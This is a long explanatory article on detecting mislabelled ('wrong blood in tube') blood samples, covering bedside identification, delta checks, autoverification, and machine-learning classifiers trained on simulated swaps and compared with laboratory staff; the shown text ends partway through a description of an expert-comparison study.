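# Machine-learning detection of mislabelled blood samples: accuracy against laboratory staff and the oversight it needs

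## Mislabelled blood samples and how laboratories look for them

A wrong blood in tube (WBIT) error occurs when a blood sample is labelled with another patient's name. Laboratories file results under the name on the label, so the error puts one person's results into another person's medical record. Hospitals try to prevent these errors at the bedside, and laboratories try to catch the ones that get through, mostly by comparing a patient's new results with earlier ones. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to make this comparison. In tests on simulated errors, the models have beaten both the laboratories' usual rules and the staff who review results, according to Farrell's *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood* (2023). Farrell, who is clinical director of chemical pathology at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney, led the work on one of the models.

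### From the bedside to the medical record

*Wrong patient details on blood sample* (2021), a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes how one hospital trust expected its staff to take blood. A staff member enters the request on a computer and collects a printed form. At the bedside, the same person checks the form against the patient's wristband and asks an open question, such as "What is your name?", so that the patient has to supply the name rather than just agree to it. The staff member then draws the blood and labels the tube before leaving the bedside. A porter carries the tube to the laboratory, where an analyser measures the blood. Software or a member of the laboratory staff (the scientists and technicians who review results) releases the results to the patient's record, and a doctor acts on them.

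Two mistakes in this sequence produce a WBIT error. HSSIB calls it miscollection when the staff member takes blood from the wrong patient and labels the tube for the intended one, and mislabelling when they take blood from the right patient but put somebody else's details on the tube. The international study *Wrong blood in tube error* compiled 331 cases from 36 centres in 11 countries and found the two almost equally common.

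No later step exposes either slip by itself, because the label is complete and legible, the blood is ordinary, and the analyser measures it correctly. Brendan Graham, a data scientist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called these errors "silent" for that reason in a 2024 talk about his hospital's detection project.

A mislabelling in a maternity triage area prompted the HSSIB investigation. A midwife working alone during a twelve-and-a-half-hour shift took blood from two patients for the same three urgent tests and put Patient A's details on both sets of tubes. Laboratory staff noticed because one set arrived with Patient B's request form. If the form had matched the label, staff could not have detected the mistake from the outside of the tubes.

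Senior staff at the trust told HSSIB's investigators that the process was failsafe and that people had failed to follow it. The trust's maternity unit had recorded 16 WBIT errors in 2017 and, after retraining everyone, still recorded four in 2018. The investigators put more weight on working conditions, such as fatigue, interruptions and too few qualified staff. Direct observation supports them on at least one point, that practice can differ greatly from the written procedure. *Preanalytical Phase Errors* reports that 73 nurses in one hospital, observed drawing 337 blood samples, labelled the tubes before drawing the blood 80% of the time. Such shortcuts are easy to keep taking because most presumably still end with the right blood in the right tube.

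The UK's Serious Hazards of Transfusion scheme (SHOT) collects reports of transfusion errors and near misses. Hospitals sent it 992 reports of "wrong blood in tube" (WBIT) errors in 2025, up from 899 the year before (Hughes and Poles, 2026, *Error Reports with No Harm*). In another chapter of the same SHOT report, Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy found that the main cause in 394 of these cases was that staff had not identified the patient correctly, and in 335 that they had labelled the tube away from the patient's side. Staff made both errors in 219 of those 729 cases. The most common background factor was a busy environment.

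### What the errors do to patients

The gravest danger is a transfusion of the wrong blood group. People of group O carry antibodies that attack red cells of groups A and B, and the reaction can kill. *Mismatched transfusion of 8 AB0-incompatible units of packed red blood cells* (Rudlof, Just and colleagues, 2011) describes a 64-year-old woman in Germany with a suspected ruptured spleen, whose haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells) had dropped to a life-threatening 2.7 g/dl. The laboratory received two tubes with her name on printed labels. The technician on duty tested one and found group A, so the hospital gave her eight units of group A red cells. The next morning a second technician tested the other tube and found group O. Genetic tests and an old record from another hospital confirmed group O, so the tube tested first had held another patient's blood.

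An anaesthetist's bedside check during the emergency also gave the woman's blood group as A, probably because she had already received two units of group A blood. She died four weeks later. Rudlof and colleagues attribute her death to the initial treatment of an undiagnosed metabolic disease, porphyria, and report no sign of the violent reaction they had feared. The WBIT error went undetected through several checks in a row but, by their account, did not cause her death. It is hard to say how often patients need this kind of luck, but among the 719 reports from 2025 that gave both blood groups, Rosa and colleagues count 336 in which the intended patient could have received incompatible red cells.

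A WBIT error in an ordinary blood test harms patients when doctors act on the wrong results. The usual test in these cases is the complete blood count (CBC), which measures red cells, white cells and platelets and is called a full blood count in British hospitals. In a case from SHOT (2026), a nurse took blood from two patients on a ward and swapped the labels on their tubes. The second patient's haemoglobin seemed to have fallen from 90 to 70 g/L, and staff transfused two units of red cells. The next day, a pharmacist thought the chemistry results from the same blood draw looked wrong. By then the second patient's haemoglobin was 129 g/L. The first patient's repeat test gave 77 g/L, and that patient did not need a transfusion either.

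Two records were wrong in that case, and so was every test from each set of tubes. Blood Matters' *Serious Transfusion Incident Reporting (STIR)* (2023), a bulletin from the Australian state of Victoria, warns that a single error can harm more than one patient and spoil the other specimens that staff collected at the same time.

Few cases of this second sort are documented. SHOT's *Avoidable Transfusions* (2026) lists 50 transfusion decisions in 2025 that relied on an inaccurate result, three of them because of WBIT errors in blood counts. SHOT's *Avoidable Transfusions* (2024), covering 2023, also lists three such cases. But SHOT collects only errors that involve transfusion, so it does not cover a wrong drug dose or a missed diagnosis after a swapped blood count.

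### How often it happens

Nobody knows how many WBIT errors occur, because only the errors that somebody notices can be counted. Estimates in papers about detection vary. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, give about 1 in 1,000 samples and add that under-reporting probably makes this too low. Graham gives 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 5,000, and Farrell gives about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300. Sürmeli and colleagues and Graham take their figures from earlier literature, while Farrell does not say who did the counting behind his.

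Most counts of mislabelled samples come from transfusion departments, where a patient's blood group is a nearly permanent marker of identity. If a tube tests as group A and the patient's record says group O, there has been an error. The largest recent UK count is the National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *2022 Audit of Blood Sample Collection & Labelling* (2022). In October 2022 the participating hospitals received 528,935 transfusion samples and formally investigated 92 wrong blood in tube (WBIT) incidents. The audit gives the rate as 1 in 5,882, apparently after rounding it to 0.017%; the raw counts give 1 in 5,749. The 2012 audit found 99 incidents over three months, a rate of 1 in 8,547.

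That may reflect a real deterioration, better detection, or both. From 2012, UK hospitals had to test a patient's blood group on two separate occasions before issuing blood of that specific group, and each second test could reveal that the first tube had held the wrong blood. Hospitals find more errors when they look harder, and those that investigate informally or never compare samples report none. Of the 176 sites that answered, 119 reported none that month.

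Other counts spread further in both directions:

- HSSIB cites a range of 1 in 1,986 to 1 in 3,448 for transfusion samples.
- *Analysis of wrong blood in tube phlebotomy events* gives about 4.8 per 10,000, roughly 1 in 2,100, for a hospital blood centre in a lower-middle-income country.
- Harris (2014) reports about 1 in 12,000, or some three errors a year, at a hospital in Wolverhampton.

Differences in detection may not explain the whole spread. The Wolverhampton hospital had an earlier blood group on file for 91% of its samples, so it was well placed to notice mix-ups, yet it found few. Its staff may have labelled tubes more carefully, though a count of three a year is weak evidence for this.

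Most of the machine-learning work concerns blood counts and chemistry tests, for which the audit calls the rate unknown "but likely to be greater". One reason to believe this is that strict national rules in the UK require staff to label each transfusion sample by hand or with a label printed on the spot. HSSIB notes that other samples need only follow local policy and may carry labels printed in advance. A blood count also includes nothing like a blood group that could prove a mismatch afterwards. HSSIB's advisers guessed that hospitals take 100 to 1,000 times as many of these other samples as transfusion samples, so even a low rate would mean many errors.

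### Checks at the bedside

Positive patient identification means scanning the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the tube when taking blood, so that software can confirm they match. British documents often use the phrase more loosely, for any proper identity check. HSSIB judged that electronic systems can reduce WBIT errors and recommended that the health service adopt them.

In the 2022 audit, 137 of 181 sites still relied entirely on handwritten tube labels, and only six always used labels printed at the bedside. Four sites had gone fully electronic for both labels and request forms. Laboratories rejected 2.3% of samples from these four sites for labelling faults, against 5.9% from fully handwritten sites, but a legibility check cannot catch a clear printed label for the wrong patient. The four sites reported 11 WBIT errors in 17,601 samples, about 1 in 1,600, while 21 handwritten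 sites reported four in 37,071. Six of the 11 came from a single site. The auditors rightly draw no conclusion from so few sites, but they warn that staff can come to rely on the equipment and neglect the identity check, or find workarounds that save time.

Transfusion has one more safeguard, a second sample that a different person should take at a different time. Blood counts have no such rule, so if the bedside check fails, the laboratory can detect the error only if the results look odd.

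### Delta checks

A delta check is a rule that holds a result when it differs from the patient's previous result by more than a set limit. Laboratories express the difference in three ways:

- Absolute change = new result − previous result
- Percentage change = 100 × (new result − previous result) ÷ previous result
- Change per unit time = (new result − previous result) ÷ time between the two samples

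*Use of middleware data to dissect and optimize hematology autoverification* (Starks, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule used at the University of Iowa's hospital laboratory. The laboratory held back a platelet count (platelets are the cell fragments that help blood to clot) if the count had changed by 50% in either direction within seven days.

Suppose a laboratory applies this rule to two samples. Patient A's platelet count was 240 billion per litre two days ago. Today's tube is labelled with A's name but holds the blood of Patient B, whose count is 205. Patient C's tube is labelled correctly, but chemotherapy has lowered C's count from 180 to 80 in four days.

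| Sample | Previous | New | Absolute change | Percentage change | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's label, B's blood | 240 | 205 | −35 | −14.6% | −17.5 |
| C's label, C's blood | 180 | 80 | −100 | −55.6% | −25 |

The laboratory releases the mislabelled sample's result and holds the genuine one. Changing the limit does not help, because C's change is larger by all three formulas, so any limit tight enough to stop the mislabelled sample also stops the genuine one. This kind of failure is common because many pairs of patients have similar platelet counts, and very sick patients' counts change quickly.

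The Iowa figures give some idea of the cost. In 30 days the laboratory processed 20,576 samples, and 349 of them failed the platelet delta check. At Farrell's rate of 0.03%, about six of the 20,576 would have been WBIT errors. Even if the rule had caught all six, more than 340 of the samples it held would have been correctly labelled. (The rule had other uses. It also prompted the laboratory to recount the platelets by a more reliable method.)

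A delta check also needs an earlier result to compare with, and a recent one. For a patient's first sample there is none.

A single-measurement rule ignores everything else in the panel. If A's red cells averaged 92 femtolitres in volume and B's average 81, the mix-up in the table stands out much more clearly, since red cell size usually changes slowly. Researchers have used machine-learning models to combine many small discrepancies of this kind.

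### Autoverification and manual review

Most results are released without anyone in the laboratory reading them. In this process, called autoverification, software releases any result that triggers none of its rules. The rules may run in the laboratory information system, which stores, checks and releases results, or in middleware between that system and the analysers. They include delta checks and rules that detect abnormal cells, clumped platelets and similar problems.

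At Iowa, software released 87.8% of CBC panels without staff review before Starks and colleagues revised the rules, and 93.5% afterwards. One of the old rules held samples with a small excess of immature white cells. The researchers checked 570 of those cases and found none in which the review had revealed dangerous cells that earlier tests had missed. Dropping such holds saved close to one full-time post. However, if a WBIT error swaps the blood of two patients with unremarkable results, no rule holds the sample and the result goes straight into the record. Even a critically abnormal value did not stop automatic release at Iowa unless another rule also applied; staff telephoned the ward instead.

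When a rule holds a result, a member of laboratory staff reviews it on screen. Layouts differ between laboratories, but reviewers see much the same information: the new values, the patient's earlier values, and the warnings that stopped the result. At Iowa, a specimen could trigger up to 15 warnings at once, such as "thrombocytopenia" (too few platelets) or "delta failure". The reviewer can release the result, rerun the sample or look at the blood under a microscope. The only identification on the screen is the name that came with the tube, so the reviewer has to infer a mix-up from values that could also be explained by a bleed, a drip that diluted the sample, or a new illness.

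Laboratory staff do detect mislabelled samples from unexpected results. In one of the 2025 cases that Rosa and colleagues describe, a blood count showed low numbers of every type of cell, which did not fit the patient's earlier results, and a repeat confirmed the wrong blood in tube (WBIT) error. The laboratories then rejected the chemistry and transfusion samples from the same draw. Of all 992 reports that year, 804 concerned errors found during testing or when staff authorised the results. However, those were transfusion samples, which had a blood group to compare, and the total excludes errors that nobody detected.

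Even when laboratory staff notice a suspicious result, the patient may still be transfused. The Irish Times' *Transfusions* recounts a case in which a laboratory scientist knew a patient's usual haemoglobin and queried a low result. The doctor asked for a repeat test but prescribed two units of red cells in the meantime, and one was already running when the repeat showed that the patient did not need blood. In a 2004 case from SHOT's *Inappropriate transfusions* (2024), the laboratory asked for a repeat sample because the haemoglobin had changed so much, but the ward gave three units without ever sending one.

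Reviewers get very little practice at detecting WBIT errors. Farrell says that laboratory staff who come across a handful in a year are doing well. Figures from Iowa make this plausible. The laboratory there handled 132,432 blood-count specimens in six months, and staff manually reviewed 7.8% of them. At a rate of 0.03%, about 40 of the specimens would have been WBIT errors, and if these were no more likely than other samples to be held, staff would have reviewed about three. Delta checks should raise that number somewhat. The few errors held would still be divided among everyone on the rota, and a reviewer who released one in good faith would probably never find out.

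### Measuring how well a check works

Delta checks, staff and machine-learning models all sort samples into suspicious and not suspicious, so the same measures apply to each. A flag means that somebody should investigate the sample, but it does not prove an error. Sensitivity is the share of WBIT errors that the check flags. Specificity is the share of correctly labelled samples that it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all samples that are WBIT errors. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged samples that are errors, which is the measure that matters to the person following up the flag.

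Farrell gives the example of a model with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Applied to a million samples at a prevalence of 0.03%, it would produce these counts:

| | WBIT error | Correct label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 297 | 9,997 | 10,294 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 989,703 | 989,706 |
| Total | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

The model misses only three errors, but just 297 of its 10,294 flags are correct. That is a PPV of about 3%, so staff would investigate roughly 34 false alarms for every real mix-up. The PPV is low because there are so many correctly labelled tubes that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more false alarms than there are errors. The same model, with the same ability to tell the two kinds of sample apart, would have a PPV of 99% in a test set where half the samples are errors.

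The PPV depends on how common WBIT errors are, which is uncertain. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 9% if 1 sample in 1,000 were a WBIT error and about 2% if 1 in 5,000 were.

Most models give each sample a score, often a probability of error, and the laboratory flags samples that score above a threshold. The laboratory can adjust this balance by changing the threshold. Raising it produces fewer flags, and usually a larger share of them are real errors, but the laboratory misses some errors that a lower threshold would have caught.

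## How models are trained and tested on simulated mix-ups

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, and it normally learns from already sorted examples. To learn to detect WBIT errors, it would need thousands of blood results marked as errors and thousands marked as correct, but hospital databases don't contain these marks. Graham (2024), in *A machine learning approach to protect patients from blood tube mix ups*, describes extracting blood counts from his hospital's data warehouse and finding nothing to show which were WBIT errors. His team could not identify the errors afterwards either, since no later event in a patient's care happens only because of a mix-up.

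Staff catch too few errors to train a model on. These errors are probably also unsuitable for training, because most are presumably conspicuous, and a model trained on them would become good at finding errors that staff already find.

Researchers therefore simulate the errors. In a simulated WBIT error, a computer replaces a patient's current results with another patient's, so the record wrongly combines real results from two people. Farrell points out that a computer can produce tens of thousands of these cases, which he compares to thousands of years of laboratory experience.

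### Building the data set

Sürmeli and colleagues began with 799,721 samples from 154,998 patients, which a hospital in Detmold, Germany, had collected over more than four years. They dropped samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion, because donated red cells can make a patient's blood look like somebody else's. They also dropped patients with only one sample, and any sample that lacked any of the nine measurements in the hospital's complete blood count. That left 523,844 samples.

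The next step is to pair each sample with the same patient's previous one, because a swapped blood count can look wrong only by comparison. Research groups have set maximum gaps between the two samples ranging from 36 hours to a year. A shorter gap makes the task easier because the blood has less time to change, but it excludes more patients. Sürmeli and colleagues allowed 30 days, and for 32% of their remaining samples the previous one was taken more than a month earlier.

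To create the errors, they grouped the pairs by day and by ward. Within each group, their program repeatedly picked two pairs from different patients at random and swapped the current results, until about half the pairs in the group were wrong. Graham's team also matched patients by department and collection time, so a baby in neonatal intensive care would receive the results of another baby in the same unit. Farrell describes a simpler method that takes the replacement from any other patient.

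The choice matters because patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other. Two elderly patients on a kidney ward are harder to tell apart by their blood results than an elderly kidney patient and a healthy young man, and a nurse is much more likely to mix up samples from two patients on the same ward.

The program then subtracts the previous values from the current ones. Sürmeli and colleagues gave their models only these differences. Other groups have added the patient's age and sex, the raw values, percentage changes or the time between the samples.

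During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its output agrees as closely as possible with the known answers. The output is a score between 0 and 1, and a common threshold is 0.5. Researchers then test the model on pairs they kept out of training. Sürmeli and colleagues trained on the first 1,269 days of their data and tested on the last 316.

### A small example

Suppose a database holds two correctly labelled blood counts for each of patients A and B, whose platelet counts led the delta check to the wrong result earlier. MCV (mean corpuscular volume) is the average size of the red cells, and RDW (red cell distribution width) measures how much their size varies. The values are invented.

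| Sample | Haemoglobin (g/L) | MCV (fL) | RDW (%) | Platelets (billion/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, previous | 128 | 92 | 13.2 | 240 |
| A, current | 124 | 91 | 13.3 | 228 |
| B, previous | 119 | 81 | 15.6 | 212 |
| B, current | 121 | 81 | 15.5 | 205 |

If the program leaves the two patients alone, it produces two correct pairs. If it exchanges their current results, it produces two errors.

| Pair | Class | Haemoglobin | MCV | RDW | Platelets |
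|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's label, A's blood | Correct | −4 | −1 | +0.1 | −12 |
| B's label, B's blood | Correct | +2 | 0 | −0.1 | −7 |
| A's label, B's blood | Error | −7 | −11 | +2.3 | −35 |
| B's label, A's blood | Error | +5 | +10 | −2.3 | +16 |

MCV and RDW easily distinguish the errors from the correct pairs, but haemoglobin and platelets barely do. A laboratory with a delta check on MCV would probably have caught this swap without machine learning.

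Mix-ups are harder to detect when the two patients' blood is more alike. Suppose a tube of Patient E's blood has Patient D's label on it. The laboratory knows how much each measurement usually changes between two samples from one person, given as a standard deviation in the second column below.

| Measurement | Usual change | Change under D's label | Change ÷ usual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | 6 | −12 | 2.0 |
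| MCV (fL) | 1 | +2.2 | 2.2 |
| RDW (%) | 0.4 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Platelets (billion/L) | 25 | +55 | 2.2 |

If the laboratory sets each delta check at three times the usual change, none of the four stops this sample. But all four measurements rarely move this far at once. The squares of the numbers in the last column add up to 17.7. For correctly labelled samples, this sum would average 4 and reach 17.7 in only about 1 sample in 700, assuming the measurements vary independently and follow a bell curve. The four separate delta checks would hold about 1 in 90 correctly labelled samples and still release this one.

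A model can also use the relationships between real measurements. A bleed lowers haemoglobin and the red cell count together but does not change the size of the cells. A drip that dilutes the blood lowers all the counts. When haemoglobin falls within two days while the red cells become larger and more uniform, there are few medical explanations apart from a transfusion.

### How the algorithms use the differences

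Logistic regression multiplies the size of each difference by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training consists of finding the weights. With invented weights for the four measurements, the calculation could be:

- z = −5 + 0.05 × haemoglobin change + 0.9 × MCV change + 1.5 × RDW change + 0.03 × platelet change
- probability of error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

For the tube with D's label and E's blood, z is 0.43 and the probability is 61%, so a 50% threshold flags it. For Patient A's correct pair, the probability is 3%. The formula has to ignore plus and minus signs, because a swap raises a value as often as it lowers it. If the signs were kept, the changes in one swapped pair would raise the total and those in the other would lower it. Sürmeli and colleagues kept the signs, which may be one reason logistic regression did worse than other methods in their preliminary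 tests.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. For D's tube, the first might be whether MCV changed by more than 4 fL. It did not, so the next questions are whether RDW changed by more than 0.7 points and then whether platelets changed by more than 50. If 80% of the training pairs with the same answers were errors, the tree outputs 80%. Training tries many cut-offs for each question and keeps the one that best separates errors from correct pairs. Each path through the tree is a delta check with several conditions, which laboratory staff can read. However, the output can jump when a platelet change goes from 49 to 51, and slightly different training data can produce quite a different tree.

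A random forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees. Each tree is trained on a different random selection of the pairs and can use only a random subset of the measurements at each question, so the trees make different mistakes. One may give D's tube 80% and another 40%, depending on where their cut-offs fall. Sürmeli and colleagues chose random forests because they performed well with little tuning. They left almost all the software's settings at their defaults, so each model has 100 trees.

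Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them one after another. The first small tree gives rough predictions, and each new tree corrects part of the remaining error. If the early trees rely on MCV and give D's tube too low a score, later trees can raise the score for pairs with both a modest MCV change and an RDW change. A popular version, extreme gradient boosting (XGBoost), can handle missing measurements because each question includes a default branch for samples without the value. This is useful in a laboratory, where many samples lack part of the panel. Farrell writes that earlier models were unsuitable for routine use partly because they could not handle missing values.

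In a neural network, the differences pass through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, compares it with a threshold and passes the result through a mathematical function to the next layer. A single unit can do little more than logistic regression, but several layers can represent combinations, such as a fall in haemoglobin that counts for little unless MCV has risen. Training adjusts all the weights and thresholds together, and there are often thousands of them. Nobody can read them as a set of rules, so laboratories have to judge a network by testing it.

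### Scores in the main studies

Most of the studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of correct samples that the model wrongly flags, at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct sample. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how common errors are.

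Another measure, the F1 score, combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

It is high only if both are high. Because it includes PPV, it does depend on how common errors are.

Matthew Rosenbaum and Jason Baron of Massachusetts General Hospital published a proof of concept in 2018. According to G2 Intelligence's *AI May Cut ‘Wrong Blood in Tube’ Errors* (2018), they used 11 chemistry measurements from hospital inpatients, with 10,799 blood collections for training and 9,839 for testing. The best single measurements were urea nitrogen and creatinine, both markers of kidney function, each with an AUC of 0.84. Their best model was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. It used the current values and the sizes of the changes, and had an AUC of 0.97. When set to catch 80% of the swaps, it wrongly flagged 4% of the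 correct samples, compared with 26% for creatinine alone and 34% for urea nitrogen alone.

This model needed all 11 tests twice within 36 hours. Jackson and Cervinski (2020), in *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks*, objected that such a rule probably excluded most of the hospital's samples. They trained neural networks on several common chemistry panels, with 481,956 correct pairs and the same number of swapped ones, and allowed gaps of up to ten days between samples. The best network used a 14-test panel and had an AUC of 0.994 for samples less than 36 hours apart. Performance fell as the gap grew, but for this panel the AUC stayed above 0.95 even at five to ten days. Networks they built to accept any mixture of tests generally did no better than those for fixed panels.

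Jackson and Cervinski ran their own hospital's delta checks on the same data. The delta checks caught most of the swaps but also held many correct samples. If 1 in 200 samples were an error, at most 1.7% of the samples the delta checks held from the fixed panels would have been errors, compared with 42% for the network on a basic eight-test panel. The comparison favours the network, because they had set its threshold to catch only half of the errors. Even so, delta checks at those limits would give staff dozens of false alarms for each mix-up.

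Mitani, Doi and colleagues (2020), in *Highly accurate and explainable detection of specimen mix-up*, looked further back in each patient's history. They arranged results for 15 common blood count and chemistry measurements in runs of four, then shuffled the last set in each run among patients. Gradient boosting gave an AUC of 0.998. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reports AUCs for the same task of 0.938 for delta checks and 0.982 for an index that adds up the changes between results with fixed weights.

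Three earlier samples give a much better idea of what is normal for a patient than one. Using three also limits the method to people who have frequent blood tests. After Sürmeli and colleagues removed everyone with a single sample from the German data, 30% of the remaining patients had only two.

*A highly accurate delta check method using deep learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence of how much of the improvement comes from the algorithm and how much from using more measurements. The researchers trained six kinds of model on blood counts from one Beijing hospital and tested them on 22,460 results from another, which used a different make of analyser. The two samples in each pair could be up to a year apart. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model classified correctly.

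| Algorithm | 10 measurements | 22 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Support vector machine | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Random forest | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| Logistic regression | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| K-nearest neighbour | 88.5 | 90.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 85.5 | 87.4 |

The best-performing model was a neural network whose early layers learn regularities in the data before the last part learns to classify. Its AUC was 0.977. Logistic regression, an older and simpler method, was only two percentage points behind. Delta checks on single measurements did far worse, at 56% to 81%, even after Zhou and colleagues had optimised the limits. An index that added up the weighted changes got 90.9% right without machine learning. Most of the gain over a single delta check therefore seems to come from combining the measurements, and less from the choice of algorithm.

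Zhou and colleagues gave the network an advantage by removing about 3% of its data as extreme changes, against 1% for the weighted index and none for the single delta checks. A laboratory cannot discard its extreme results, which come from very sick patients as well as from mix-ups. This filtering could partly explain the two-point gap between the network and the index, but the 12-point gap between the network and the best single check is too large for it to explain.

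To find out which measurements contribute most to detecting mix-ups, Sürmeli and colleagues trained a random forest on each of the 511 possible combinations of the nine measurements in their CBC. The table shows the best combination for some of the sizes. The scores come from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on four fifths of the training data and test on the remaining fifth.

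| Number | Best combination | F1 (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MCV | 81.1 | 0.887 |
| 2 | MCV, RDW | 88.0 | 0.944 |
| 3 | MCV, RDW, haemoglobin | 89.8 | 0.957 |
| 4 | MCV, RDW, haemoglobin, platelets | 92.1 | 0.972 |
| 6 | The same four, white cells, MCH | 93.6 | 0.981 |
| 9 | All | 93.5 | 0.981 |

According to the paper's abstract, a model using MCV, RDW and MCH (the average amount of haemoglobin in a red cell) has an F1 score above 90%, but in the detailed results no set of three measurements quite reaches 90%. The difference is trivial, and a model using just two red-cell measurements gets most of the performance of one using all nine. Adding measurements beyond six hardly helps. On later data that the researchers had set aside, the nine-measurement model had an F1 score of 92.8% and an AUC of 0.979.

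These scores are lower than those of Mitani and colleagues or Jackson and Cervinski's best network, but that does not mean the German model is worse. Using one earlier sample, allowing a gap of up to 30 days, and swapping samples between patients on the same ward on the same day each made its task harder. Lorde and colleagues conclude that the published models cannot be compared directly because the studies differ in their questions, data and methods.

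### Why red cells identify a person

MCV is useful for detecting mix-ups because it stays stable within one person but differs between people. Red cells live for about 120 days, so the body replaces less than 1% of them each day. Even if every new cell were 10 fL larger than the old ones, the average would rise by only about 0.6 fL in a week. The spread of values in the German data suggests that two randomly chosen patients would typically differ by about 8 fL. RDW also changes slowly because it depends on the same cells. Both measurements describe the cells themselves rather than their concentration, so a drip that dilutes the blood has little effect on them.

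In the German study's nine-measurement model, the measurements with the lowest importance scores each lack one of the two properties. The concentration of haemoglobin inside red cells (MCHC) is steady but nearly the same in everyone. White cell counts differ widely between patients, but an infection can double a patient's count within a day.

The same reasoning explains why models do better on CBC results than on electrolytes, urea and creatinine (EUC), a common chemistry panel covering blood salts and kidney function. Almost everybody's sodium stays within a narrow range, so one patient's result looks much like another's. Urea and creatinine vary more between people, but dehydration or kidney injury can change them quickly, and dialysis changes them within hours. In Farrell's *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), which also tested laboratory staff, the best of eight models classified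 92.1% of EUC pairs correctly. Farrell says the best model from the simulation studies had a sensitivity and specificity of about 99%, and that models tend to do better on CBCs than on general chemistry results.

Chemistry results are not always inferior. Jackson and Cervinski's 14-test panel includes proteins and liver enzymes as well as salts and kidney markers. Its AUC of 0.994 for samples taken close together in time is higher than that of the German CBC models. EUC has only six measurements, and several of them do little to distinguish one patient from another.

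### What simulated errors leave out

Graham was not surprised that his models scored well, because his team had created the errors itself by overwriting results. Real mix-ups are not random. Matching simulated pairs by ward and day makes them more realistic, but it cannot reproduce other causes, such as two patients having the same surname. Nobody knows how closely the simulated pairs resemble real ones.

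The simulations also assume that the earlier sample was correctly labelled. If a mislabelled sample goes undetected, the patient's next, correctly labelled sample will differ from the record, and a model may flag that one instead. Whoever investigates must then work out which tube held the wrong blood.

Another problem is that researchers count undetected real errors as correct pairs. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.17 undetected errors per 1,000 samples, in addition to 1.15 detected ones. This is well above most published rates, but if it is right, 100,000 supposedly correct samples include more than 300 errors. A model that flags 1% of those samples would appear to raise 1,000 false alarms, but many of them could be real errors. Jackson and Cervinski expect undetected errors to have lowered their scores, so the published figures may understate accuracy in this respect.

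Sürmeli and colleagues plan to use a trained model to remove suspicious pairs and then retrain it on the cleaner data. This could help, but it could also remove correctly labelled pairs from patients whose blood really changed a lot. The retrained model would then have fewer examples of the patients who cause false alarms.

Because half of the training pairs are errors, a model's probabilities are also far too high for ordinary use. A score of 90% means odds of nine to one in favour of an error when errors and correct pairs are equally common. If only 0.03% of samples are errors, the same score means a chance of about 0.3%. The scores still rank samples usefully, but a laboratory cannot treat them as actual probabilities or keep a threshold of 50%.

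Finally, some studies test a model on patients whose samples were also used to train it. Sürmeli and colleagues split their data by date, so a long-term patient could appear in both sets. They accept that this may inflate the scores slightly, but note that a working laboratory would also see many of its patients again. The risk is greater in Jackson and Cervinski's study. They formed every possible pair from each patient's samples, about 25 correct pairs per patient on average, and then divided the pairs at random between training and testing, so the same blood sample could appear in both sets. Their networks also received the raw values, which make a particular patient's results easier to memorise than differences alone would. The reported AUC of 0.994 therefore probably overstates how well the network would perform on new patients.

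## Laboratory staff and models judging the same results

A high AUC does not show that a model is better than the staff who already review results. To compare them, researchers plant errors in a set of results, have both check it and count the mistakes each makes. Gregory Strylewicz and Jason Doctor ran several such comparisons in the United States in the 2000s, and Farrell ran larger ones in Sydney from 2021. Staff did not outperform the model in any of them, though some of the tests gave the model a considerable advantage.

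### Experts against a Bayesian network

Strylewicz and Doctor used a Bayesian network, a set of measurements linked by formulas for how each one depends on others. The network uses a patient's other results to calculate which values of a measurement are likely, and from that the probability that the reported value is an error. They applied it mainly to two tests, fasting glucose and HbA1c (glycated haemoglobin), in people with diabetes or at risk of it. Fasting glucose is the blood sugar at the moment of the test, and HbA1c reflects the average over the previous two or three months. The two usually rise and fall together, so the pair may be inconsistent if one comes from somebody else's blood.

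Strylewicz and Doctor (2006), in *An Evaluation of Bayesian Networks for the Real-Time Detection of Errors*, altered values in about 6% of the sets of results from 1,849 patients in a diabetes trial, mostly by 25%. Two experts whose normal work included reviewing results each looked at about 185 sets and clicked on values they thought were wrong. They found 57.7% of the errors in measurements that are naturally stable and only 8.9% in measurements that vary a lot. For HbA1c, the network found 83.7% of the errors and the experts 53.8%, at a similar specificity. These percentages are imprecise because each expert saw only about eleven faulty sets. The altered values also may not resemble another patient's results.

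The next experiment resembled a WBIT error more closely. For his doctoral dissertation, *Errors in the Clinical Laboratory*, Strylewicz (2007) generated 120 pairs of glucose and HbA1c results for imaginary people with prediabetes and switched the HbA1c in 40% of the pairs. He recruited volunteers through the email list of a professional association for clinical chemists. Each volunteer rated 60 pairs on a five-point scale from "definitely not an error" to "definitely an error", and eleven gave usable answers.

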